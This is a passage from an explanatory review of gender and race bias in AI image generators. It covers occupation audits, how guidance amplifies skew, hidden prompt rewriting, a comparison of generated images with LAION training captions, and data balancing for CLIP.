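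Most of the earlier findings therefore stand. Xu states that the experiment doesn't address the rankings of museum art, the origins of the ratings, or the caption results for women, men and LGBTQ+ people. It also doesn't contradict the shift from Black to White subjects, because perceived race depends on hair and facial features too. Abdel Magid and colleagues themselves chose not to use skin tone as a proxy for race, partly because the lighting in generated images affects it so much.

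LAION's predictor filters web images, many of them photographs, so its scores on real faces are a better guide than its scores on synthetic ones to how the filter changes the mix of skin tones in a dataset. Reward models mostly score generated images, so a preference that appears only on synthetic faces can still change which images developers select, even if it comes from a quirk in how the generator renders skin.

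## The case that the image generator adds bias of its own

Even without filters or reward models, a generator could exaggerate the skew in its training data. A generator that fit the data perfectly would only reproduce that skew, so any exaggeration needs an explanation. The main possible explanations are prompts that don't specify gender or race, a setting called guidance, and the tendency of neural networks to rely on whatever is easiest to recognise.

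### Early comparisons with the workforce

The suspicion that image generators add bias of their own began with audits of the first popular ones. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures for each of ten occupations, from prompts such as "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". They used CLIP to turn each face into a vector, then labelled the face with the gender and race whose average vector in the Chicago Face Database was closest. They compared the results with US labour statistics for 2021.

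The generator depicted all housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants as female. It depicted 99% of software developers as White, compared with 56% in the workforce. For cooks and chefs, it reversed the real difference rather than exaggerating it. White people make up a larger share of cooks than of chefs in the workforce, but most of the generated cooks were non-White and most of the chefs were White. Bianchi and colleagues connect this with prestige, since chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks.

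Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, studied pictures of 146 occupations from three systems: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. To avoid assigning a gender to each face, they generated reference pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted these into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then counted how often each occupation's pictures fell into clusters where the word "woman" was prominent among the prompts. The table divides the occupations into five groups by women's share of the US workforce in each occupation.

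| Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The figures are lower than the workforce share almost everywhere, which looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of every majority. Exaggerating every majority would have made the figures lower than the workforce share in the top rows and higher in the bottom ones. The clusters are only a rough stand-in for women's share of the pictures, but automatic captions ranked the generators in the same order. Of the captions that mentioned a gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2.

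Neither audit shows that a generator amplified the bias in its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the comparison by Bianchi and colleagues. If 99% of the web photographs captioned "software developer" showed White people, Stable Diffusion would only have reproduced that imbalance.

Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 more systems that other developers had built by training Stable Diffusion further, and some produced more diverse pictures than others. This suggests that the bias doesn't depend only on the data scraped at the start. Later training can change it too, though the new images used in that training may be the reason.

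### What the prompt leaves out

Bianchi and colleagues point out that a generator has to supply everything the prompt leaves open, such as a person's gender. This alone doesn't add bias, but it makes the result depend on the model's defaults for the words in the prompt.

Part of that default may come from the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into vectors. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. They measured similarity in the text vectors, during the removal of noise and in the finished pictures. The neutral version was closer to the masculine one, and the gap was already present in the text vectors. The pattern held for all three models, although version 1.4 uses a different text encoder from the other two.

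Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text encoder. This is plausible because the text encoder runs before the rest of the model, but that order doesn't prove it. A small difference between text vectors might not affect the later stages, or those stages could learn the same default from their own training images. A stronger test would be to replace the text encoder, retrain the generator on the same images and check whether the default changes.

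### How guidance exaggerates what is typical

Nearly every user of these models relies on classifier-free guidance, the prompt-following setting that amplified GLIDE's biases. During training, the developers hide some of the captions, so that the network also learns to make pictures without a prompt. When it later generates a picture, the program makes two predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

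prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the program uses only the prediction made with the prompt. The usual settings are higher, for example 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2, a recent model from Black Forest Labs. Raising w gives pictures that match the prompt better but vary less.

In an idealised version of guidance, the probability of generating picture x from prompt c is proportional to

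p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

where p(x|c) is the picture's probability with the prompt and p(x) its probability without one. With w above 1, the formula favours pictures that are much more likely with the prompt than without it.

Suppose a model without guidance draws men in 75% of its pictures of engineers and in 55% of its pictures when it has no prompt. At w = 3, the relative weights are

- men: 0.75³ / 0.55² = 1.395
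- women: 0.25³ / 0.45² = 0.077

Men's share is 1.395 / (1.395 + 0.077) = 95%. Even if the training data contained exactly 75% men and the model learned this proportion perfectly, the user would see a woman in one of every 20 pictures instead of one in four.

The example treats gender as the only difference between pictures. In a real generator, guidance acts on whole images, so it may boost a picture of a woman in a hard hat beside a turbine more than a plain portrait of a man. The formula is also only an approximation. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as holding locally, at a given stage of noise removal, and the errors can build up over the whole process.

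Experiments confirm that an image generator can add bias of its own. Roos and colleagues trained small generators on datasets whose bias they had set or already knew. In one dataset, most images of each handwritten digit had the same background colour, and in another, most young faces were female and most old faces male. With strong guidance, the generated images were more biased than the training data, and with weak guidance they could be less biased. The trained model was the same each time, so the guidance setting must have caused the difference. These generators worked from simple labels instead of written prompts, but their images could be compared directly with the training data, a comparison missing from the workforce audits.

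Like guidance, the number of steps used to remove the noise can affect bias. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, or from about one woman in 20 pictures to one in 77. More steps produced more men, even after a score for picture quality had stopped improving.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used written prompts to ask newer generators for faces of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales, and used CLIP to label the gender. With a 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, the gap between the lowest and highest share of women in an occupation across the five scales averaged 15.9 percentage points.

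The figures for FLUX.2 also limit how much of the skew guidance can explain. At the most skewed setting, the share of women was on average 44.3 points away from an even split. Changing the guidance setting reduced that gap by at most 15.9 points, so it was still at least 28 points at every other setting, including w = 1, where there is no guidance. Even without guidance, then, one gender would make up at least 78% of the images for an occupation on average. That skew could come from the data, the text encoder or the training.

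### Why guidance favours men more often

Guidance doesn't push every occupation away from an even split. It pushes each one away from what the model draws without a prompt. If those pictures show mostly women, an occupation with a small female majority can end up mostly male. Suppose women make up 61% of the pictures without a prompt. At w = 3, the idealised formula gives these results:

| Women without guidance | Women at w = 3 |
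|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 92% |

The first and last occupations start equally far from an even split, but the male majority grows more than the female majority. In the middle row, the majority switches from one gender to the other.

Kim and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in real generators. They combined 25 occupations with four prompt wordings and compared low with high guidance. With FLUX.2, guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96% of the cases where most workers are men, but in only 40% of those where most are women. With Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%. Guidance switched from favouring men to favouring women at about 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, which suggests that both models lean female without a prompt.

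To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with one shifted slightly towards "male" and left the rest of the model alone. The turning points moved to 52% and 50%. The difference between male and female amplification almost disappeared in Stable Diffusion 3 and fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points in FLUX.2. This is good evidence that guidance causes part of the asymmetry. Guidance could also have contributed to the shift towards men in older models, including in the categories that were mostly female in LAION-400M but mostly male in Stable Diffusion's pictures. However, they didn't run this analysis on those versions.

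### When gender is easier to recognise than the job

Research on classifiers, which label images instead of making them, suggests another source of amplification. For *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) took standard collections of small images and randomly divided the classes into "positive" and "negative". They then created two groups by inverting some of the images. In a biased training set, they might invert 30% of the positive images and 70% of the negative ones. Inversion was unrelated to the images' content, but it gave the classifier a clue to the label.

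Whenever the link between inversion and label was real but imperfect, the classifiers relied too much on inversion and predicted a stronger link than the data contained. Early in training, they amplified the bias heavily if inversion was easier to recognise than the class, but weakened it if the class was easier. Very small networks also amplified the bias more, perhaps because they could learn little beyond the easiest features.

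Classifiers have a reason to amplify bias that generators lack, because they have to commit to one answer. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always if the classes are hard to tell apart. If 60% of a set of indistinguishable images are positive, the best guess for every one of them is "positive". A generator trained on 60% men can still draw women 40% of the time. This difference weakens the parallel with images of people, even though gender is often visible from a face alone, while recognising an engineer may require a uniform, a tool or a workplace.

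Guidance brings the classifier's problem back. By Bayes' rule, the idealised formula can also be written as

p(x) × p(c|x)^w

where p(c|x) is the probability that a picture x goes with the prompt c. This is what a classifier estimates. If the model's implicit classifier treats a male face as evidence for "engineer", guidance will favour male faces.

Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to steer a generator of celebrity faces towards blond hair or a smile. As they increased the classifier's influence, the share of women varied by 39 percentage points for blond hair and 21 for smiling. They then retrained the classifier, without changing the generator, so that its scores followed a similar distribution for women and men. The variation fell to 12 points for blond hair and 3.5 for smiling.

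The experiment shows that a biased classifier can make a generator's pictures more biased. It doesn't show that this happens because gender is easy to recognise, which was the reason in the experiments by Hall and colleagues. Testing that would require training text-to-image generators on data with the same gender skew but with occupations that are easier or harder to recognise. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind.

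### Audits of current generators

The defaults of newer commercial generators can be extreme, and they don't all point the same way. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana. Each produced 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts that say nothing about the person. Software labelled the faces, with these results for the share of men:

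| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99% | 14% |
| "a person" | 64% | 1% |
| "an individual" | 92% | 10% |
| "someone" | 28% | 1% |

Both systems drew people whom the software classified as White in about 96% of the pictures. Google's system defaulted to women and OpenAI's mostly to men, except when the prompt was "someone". It is hard to see how the web alone could cause both defaults. Something the companies did differently must matter, but that could be how they selected images, tuned their models or changed the prompts.

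Results for open models are mixed. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade, and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. The results for FLUX.2 show that newer models aren't always so balanced. Findings also depend on how bias is measured. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found gender and ethnicity biases in five generators, including Midjourney 6.1 and FLUX.1, but the standard measures agreed only partly with users' ratings of the pictures.

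The broadest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined how attractive the generated people look rather than who appears. It tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro, FLUX.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. The prompts specified the person's sex and racial, ethnic or national group but never mentioned beauty. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, human raters found the faces more attractive than those in photographs of real people.

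The researchers' two main attractiveness scores, both automatic, were higher for White faces than for Black faces in every generator's pictures. The scoring models may favour White faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs. The gaps were 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. Bias in the scoring can't easily explain this increase. But the photographs weren't the generators' training images, so filters that favour attractive pictures could have widened the gap before training began.

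### Hidden prompt rewriting

Audits of commercial systems have another weakness. Many of these systems, like ChatGPT with DALL·E 3, have a language model rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and on the companies' websites they can't see the rewritten prompt.

Rewriting can hide a generator's bias. Suppose a generator draws men in 95% of its pictures of engineers when the prompt mentions no gender. A language model adds "male" to 40% of the prompts and "female" to another 40%, and leaves the rest alone. If the generator follows these instructions, men's share of the pictures is

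40% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%

If a language model rewrote users' prompts to reduce bias, an audit of the pictures would find only a mild skew, although the generator itself hadn't changed. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) found that such rewriting made the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux significantly more diverse, although some strayed from what the user had asked for.

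In February 2024, such a correction went wrong in Google's Gemini chatbot. Users who asked for German soldiers from the Second World War got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers also produced people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Many observers blamed hidden additions to the prompts, though Google's explanation mentioned only tuning.

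An auditor would have learned little about the generator's training data from those pictures. Someone who counted only skin tones might have concluded that the web scrape was unusually diverse, when the diversity came from the company's attempt to counteract the scrape's skew.

Rewriting a prompt can also add stereotypes. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room". They submitted each in English without naming a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place. DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 all returned their rewritten prompts, so the researchers could examine the words the language model had added.

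The rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. For non-Western and non-English-speaking places, the language models made larger changes and inserted the same few stereotypical words into prompts on unrelated subjects. To test whether this affected the pictures, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts to FLUX.2 and a version of Stable Diffusion XL, neither of which rewrites prompts itself, and kept all other settings the same. The rewritten prompts led to more stereotyped pictures, so the rewriting must have caused the difference. The test covered only English prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and it examined culture, not gender or race.

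Hidden changes to prompts could explain some puzzling results in other audits. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders in DALL·E's pictures of occupations and credited OpenAI's safeguards, while Luccioni and colleagues found DALL·E 2 the least diverse of their three systems. They used OpenAI's programming interface and couldn't tell whether it altered their prompts. The drop in the share of men from 99% for "a human being" to 28% for "someone" could come from GPT Image 1.5 itself or from a language model that rewrote the two phrases differently. Balestri analysed only the finished pictures, so we can't tell which was responsible.

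## Are generated images more biased than the training data?

Few audits compare a generator's images with its training data. In 2023, two research groups compared images from early Stable Diffusion models with the LAION training data. Both found that the generated images were, on average, more skewed than the training images. Researchers dispute whether the generator caused the difference.

### 150 occupations without a uniform direction

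Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, used CLIP to search the English part of LAION-5B for images matching phrases such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". The search covered about 150 occupations and found 1.83 million images. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 250 images for each occupation from the same phrases, and labelled gender in both sets with the same classifier.

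The generated pictures were more skewed than the training images for 56% of the occupations, less skewed for 22%, and within four percentage points of them for the remaining 22%. Pictures of coaches matched the data, and pictures of designers were more balanced. Teachers were almost evenly split in the data but not in the pictures, and the majority gender switched for aides. Overall, the median share moved further towards men in the 86 occupations that leaned male and further towards women in the 64 that leaned female.

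Chance accounts for some of the variation. If an occupation is 70% male in the training data and a generator copies that share perfectly, the male share in a sample of 250 images will still differ from 70% by more than four points about one time in six. But these differences will be about equally common in each direction, so chance can't explain why amplification was more than twice as common as softening.

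The choice of training images is a bigger problem. Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to select images by how they looked, regardless of their captions, but a generator learns the word "firefighter" from images captioned with it. CLIP may also have given higher scores to stereotypical faces, which would make the training data look more skewed than it was and hide some of the amplification. Friedrich and colleagues set a low similarity threshold to limit this effect, but they couldn't determine which part of the system caused the extra skew in the generated images.

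### From 12.57 points to 0.68

Seshadri and colleagues searched the captions instead. For each of 62 occupations, they drew a random sample of 500 LAION images whose captions contained the occupation. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 generate 500 pictures from each of four prompts:

- "A photo of the face of an engineer"
- "A portrait photo of an engineer"
- "A photo of an engineer smiling"
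- "A photo of an engineer at work"

In a check on 200 images, 98% of CLIP's gender labels matched the majority verdict of seven people.

Version 1.4 appeared to amplify the bias by 12.57 percentage points on average. But the training captions were longer and more specific than the prompts, and 59.5% of them revealed the person's gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name, which the prompts never did. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with training captions that were more like the prompts.

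Leaving out every caption that revealed gender lowered the amplification to 8.66 points. Separately, replacing the random sample with the 500 captions most similar to each prompt lowered it to 6.76 points. The researchers measured similarity with a text model unrelated to Stable Diffusion so that CLIP's associations wouldn't affect the selection.

The word "president" shows why the training captions used for comparison should be similar to the prompt. The random captions included presidents of a charity, a business association and a cricket board. Stable Diffusion drew national leaders, usually American ones, and the captions most similar to the prompt were also mostly about national leaders. The gender shares in the random sample are therefore little help in judging how faithfully the model learned to draw national leaders.

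Combining the two adjustments left 4.35 points. The table gives the results for version 1.4, in percentage points:

| Training captions used | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 | 12.57 |
| Random sample without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 6.76 |
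| Most similar, without gender words | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 | 4.35 |

Version 1.5 followed the same pattern, falling from 12.07 to 3.59 points.

The researchers then changed the prompts instead of the captions, using the original random sample of captions as prompts and generating ten pictures from each. The average amplification was only 0.68 points. Most individual occupations were close to their training shares, so the low average isn't the result of large errors cancelling out.

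This close match is partly unsurprising, because almost any working generator will draw a woman if the caption says "female mechanic". When captions revealed gender, the pictures matched it 98.4% of the time. Captions without gender words are a harder test, and amplification for those was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures are small, but neither is likely to be due to chance alone.

Stable Diffusion might also have done well because it had memorised the captions. To check, Seshadri and colleagues had a language model paraphrase them and used the paraphrases as prompts. Amplification was 0.69 points overall and 2.49 points for captions without gender words, almost the same as with the original captions.

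### Captions mention gender when it is unexpected

Gender words matter so much because people don't use them evenly. Among the LAION images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women revealed the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men. Across occupations, the more women there were in the images, the less often captions for women revealed their gender (r = −0.46).

Captions that don't mention gender therefore show a more stereotyped world than the dataset as a whole. Suppose women make up a share r of an occupation's images, and captions reveal gender for a share f of the women and m of the men. Among the remaining captions, the share of women is

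r × (1 − f) / (r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × (1 − m))

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training sample. With f = 0.68 and m = 0.30, the formula gives

0.176 × 0.32 / (0.176 × 0.32 + 0.824 × 0.70) = 0.089

Only about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender are women, half the share in the full sample. A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so a generator that had learned its training data perfectly would draw women roughly 9% of the time.

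Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with engineers. Suppose a dataset has 200 captioned images of engineers, and 100 of the captions reveal gender while 100 don't. Women appear in 40 of the first group's images and 10 of the second's, or 25% overall. Bias is measured as the distance from an even 50% split, so the bias of the full dataset is 25 points. If the generator draws women in 10% of its pictures, its bias is 40 points, an amplification of 15. Relative to only the captions that, like the prompt, don't mention gender, the amplification is zero, because women also appear in 10% of those images.

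Women made up 20.6% of the engineers in the training sample but between 0% and 2.6% of those in pictures from version 1.4, depending on the prompt. If captions include gender words as often for engineers as for mechanics, women would be about 11% of the engineers in captions without gender words. Gender words would then explain roughly half of the gap, leaving 8 to 11 percentage points unexplained.

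### Artefact or amplification?

These results may mean that Stable Diffusion reproduces the biases in its data, and that most of the measured amplification is an artefact of comparing short prompts with long captions. Seshadri and colleagues lean towards this reading, concluding that the model nearly mimics the data's biases once prompts and captions match. Girrbach and colleagues found a strong correlation between gender shares in LAION-400M and in Stable Diffusion's images, which is consistent with this reading.

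Generators that don't use text provide further support. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on celebrity faces and fashion photographs without captions, prompts or guidance. They used the same classifier to compare 10,000 generated images with real ones. For clear-cut attributes of the celebrities, such as being male or wearing glasses, the share of images with each attribute differed by only 0.71 percentage points on average between the two sets.

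For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as being young or smiling, the average difference was 3.25 points. The classifier must label each face yes or no, and many faces lie close to the dividing line, so a slight change in the generated faces can move many of them across it. This matters for measuring age bias, because a shift in the share of "young" faces may reflect a very small change in how old the faces look.

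The experiment suggests that learning from images doesn't, by itself, change the gender balance much, but it doesn't settle the question for text-to-image models. Zhang and colleagues measured overall shares, and a generator could match the training data's share of men while exaggerating the link between men and some other feature. They also warn that the results may not hold for other datasets. Even in their tests, a smaller model and one with an older design shifted the shares more.

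The other reading focuses on what users see. People usually write short prompts, and someone who asks for "a photo of an engineer" gets pictures that are more skewed than the dataset's pictures of engineers. Even if the way people write captions explains this, users still see the skewed pictures. The 12.57-point figure describes their experience better than the 0.68, because hardly anyone uses a LAION caption as a prompt.

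Later researchers have cited the study in support of different conclusions. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) cites it as evidence that models amplify bias beyond their training data. Roos and colleagues cite it as showing that the difference between captions and prompts explains most, but not all, of the amplification. Zhang and colleagues cite it alongside the study by Friedrich and colleagues and call the evidence inconclusive.

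The readings are compatible because they concern different questions. Comparing the images with all the captions shows how far a user's results depart from the dataset, while comparing them with only the captions that resemble the prompts shows how much of that gap the generator adds. The generator's contribution appears to be modest. Using similar captions cut the gap by about two-thirds, from 12.57 to 4.35 points, and 4.35 points is an upper estimate of the generator's contribution if those captions still differ from the prompts in ways that matter.

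The explanation also suggests that changing the captions could reduce amplification. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use. Many developers now replace alt text with machine-written captions, which could reduce or increase the bias. If the captioning model mentions gender equally often for women and men, the images captioned without gender words will have the same gender balance as the dataset. If it writes "a female engineer" for women and "an engineer" for men, the word "engineer" on its own will become even more strongly associated with men.

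### What the comparison doesn't explain

With the fairest selection of captions, amplification was still statistically significant for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling". That doesn't mean amplification for those two was zero. The "smiling" prompt had 3.06 points of amplification and the "at work" prompt had 4.05, so their results are closer than the difference in significance suggests.

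The "portrait" prompt stands out, with 8.72 points remaining. Its pictures were much more male for many occupations. Women made up 29% of the attorneys in the training sample. In the pictures from version 1.4, they made up 9% with the "portrait" prompt, 43% with "face" or "smiling", and 65% with "at work". The same generator can therefore seem to amplify, soften or reverse a bias, depending on a few words in the prompt that are unrelated to gender.

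Prompt wording also affects how to interpret other experiments. Roos and colleagues used the "portrait" wording when they found that 95% to 99% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's lawyers were men. With version 1.4, that wording produced 92% men, while the other three wordings produced between 52% and 74%. They didn't compare the generated lawyers with LAION, because reproducing the caption matching would have been too complex. Their experiment therefore shows that the generation settings change the skew, but not whether the result is above or below the share of men among lawyers in the training data.

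Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the training data and the generated images. The published gender shares show that 14 of the 62 occupations switched majority with the "face" prompt in the original comparison. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training sample but 82.5% of those in the generated images. Among supervisors, the share of women fell from 65% to 18%. Nine occupations switched with all four prompts.

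Applying the formula to these occupations as well would raise the headline average for the "face" prompt only slightly, from 10.24 to about 10.8 points. But the formula can't detect a reversal, and the women's share in the 14 occupations moved by an average of about 30 points. Eight of them became mostly female and six mostly male, so a general shift towards men can't explain the pattern.

Differences between captions and prompts may explain some of these reversals, as they did for "president". A caption containing "supervisor" might describe an elected county official, while the prompt might suggest a factory supervisor. But without an analysis of those occupations, the claim that the generator reproduces its data applies only to occupations where the majority stayed the same.

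OpenAI never published the data used to train CLIP's text encoder, and researchers can't tell from LAION's captions what associations the encoder had learned before Stable Diffusion's training began. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the encoder's effect from that of other factors.

Later work suggests that the encoder matters, but findings differ on how much. *LightFair* (2025) compares CLIP's text vectors for 80 occupations with its average vectors for pictures of men and women. The more an occupation's text vector leaned toward one gender, the more skewed its generated pictures tended to be. For six occupations, the gender imbalance was larger in the vectors of the generated pictures than in the text vectors, and *LightFair* takes this as evidence that the image network amplifies the encoder's bias. This evidence is less convincing because it compares distances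 between text vectors with distances between picture vectors, and the same distance doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of bias in both.

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, also conclude that turning noise into a picture adds bias of its own. *FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators based on 16 occupations, instead identifies the text encoder and the way it steers the video as the main source. None of these results has LAION as its baseline, so they can't be used to divide the remaining 4.35 points between the encoder and the rest of the model. Guidance may also contribute, but Seshadri and colleagues kept it at 7.5 throughout, so they did not test its effect.

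Some of the remaining 4.35 points may not be amplification. The researchers detected first names with software that probably works less well for non-Western names, so some captions in the group without gender words may still have revealed gender. Others contained indirect clues, such as a description of clothing or a beard. Better matching could therefore lower the figure further.

The study covers only perceived binary gender, English captions and occupations. The same mechanism could be stronger for race. Captions often leave whiteness unmentioned, so if they name race mainly for people who aren't White, the images whose captions don't mention race will show a Whiter population than the full dataset. A short prompt that doesn't mention race would then produce a Whiter set of pictures, even from a generator that reproduced its training data exactly. Nobody appears to have tested this, and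 the comparison by Girrbach and colleagues was inconclusive for race.

### Newer generators

No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison on another generator. One reason is that few developers release their training data. Researchers studying newer models have mostly gone back to comparing generated images with labour statistics.

Newer models still have large gender gaps compared with the US workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four generations of Stable Diffusion using 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations and five prompt wordings. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the model. The largest gaps were in occupations with nearly equal numbers of women and men, partly because very one-sided occupations have little room to become more so.

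The direction of the skew also differs between model families. Girrbach and colleagues studied five open generators and found that in mostly female occupations, Flux models exaggerated the female majority more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models did the opposite. A result from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may therefore be weak evidence about Flux, even if both learned from similar web images.

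Researchers could test this with MONET, the open dataset with machine-written captions, by counting how often its captions mention gender for women and men in each occupation, training a generator on it, and comparing the images generated from short prompts with those generated from matching captions. They could address two of the largest gaps in the original study by including occupations whose majority gender differs between the training and generated images, and by repeating the test with a different text encoder.

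## Does changing the training data change the bias?

If an image generator's bias comes mainly from its data, changing the data should change the bias. To test this, researchers have to train models on different versions of the data and compare the results. They can't test it by comparing a finished generator with its training set, because the data stays the same.

Researchers have tried balancing the data, adding captions in other languages, enlarging the dataset and keeping images that filters would discard. They tested the first three changes on CLIP or similar models, which match images with texts but can't generate images. For the fourth, they trained image generators but didn't measure who appeared in the pictures. OpenAI's reweighting of its filtered data therefore remains one of the few experiments on how a change in the data affects a text-to-image model's gender bias.

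### Balancing the data for CLIP

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 CLIP models on WebLI, Google's collection of image-text pairs from the public web. They trained some on the original data and others on a version in which they had balanced perceived gender. They distinguish two kinds of bias:

- **Representation bias** is the gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target. If 80% of the people shown are men and the target is 50%, it is 30 percentage points.
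- **Association bias** is the difference in how often a label occurs with one group and with another. If 5% of the men in a dataset are engineers and 2% of the women are, it is 3 points.

When there are several groups or labels, bias is measured by the largest gap. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men has no representation bias, but it can still show the women as nurses and the men as engineers.

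The researchers' algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), tackles both. It gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of keeping that pair. In a simplified case with one person per picture, let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if the person is an engineer and 0 otherwise. The weights must satisfy two conditions, within a small tolerance:

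average of q × (s − π) = 0

average of q × (s − π) × y = 0

The first condition brings women's share of the whole dataset to π, and the second does the same among engineers. M4 searches for weights that meet the conditions while staying as close as possible to a uniform rate. If the conditions conflict, it allows some violations but penalizes them.

In this invented example, 1,000 pictures show 45% women overall and 25% women among engineers, and the target is 50%:

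| | Pictures | Weight | Pictures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female engineers | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Male engineers | 30 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Other women | 440 | 1 | 440 |
| Other men | 520 | 0.85 | 440 |

Removing 100 pictures, all of men, has brought both shares to 50%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also kept 90% of their data, the most they could keep while satisfying their conditions. OpenAI had a more modest goal for DALL·E 2 and weighted the training images only to restore the proportions of the unfiltered scrape.

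The researchers balanced gender in both the captions and the images. They also made a second version of the data that removed the link between gender and other things, such as computers and briefcases. Without this second change, a model might still associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

The researchers measured representation bias in the trained models with photographs from ImageNet, few of which show people. A model without the bias should match these photographs equally well with "man" and "woman". Balancing the data brought the two scores closer together, and the second version of the data often narrowed the gap further. Training on more of the original data did not narrow it.

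They measured association bias by comparing how strongly the models matched photographs of women and men with the names of occupations. Longer training on the original data increased this bias, and balancing the data reduced it. Here the second version did worse than simple balancing, probably because its extra conditions competed with those for occupations.

Representation bias in CLIP depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. If generators learn as CLIP does, adding diverse examples late in training, as OpenAI has proposed, would correct the overall balance of women and men more easily than an association bias, such as drawing almost no female engineers.

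Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with their captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attributed both effects to the loss of pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but appear in over 40% of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The models could still tell women from men about as well as before.

The performance loss disappeared in a larger test with SigLIP, a newer CLIP-type model. The researchers first removed poorly matched image-text pairs, then trained one model with balancing and one without, each on 10 billion examples. Balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and also improved the caption-matching scores.

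To measure association bias, they showed SigLIP one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest difference:

| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
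| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

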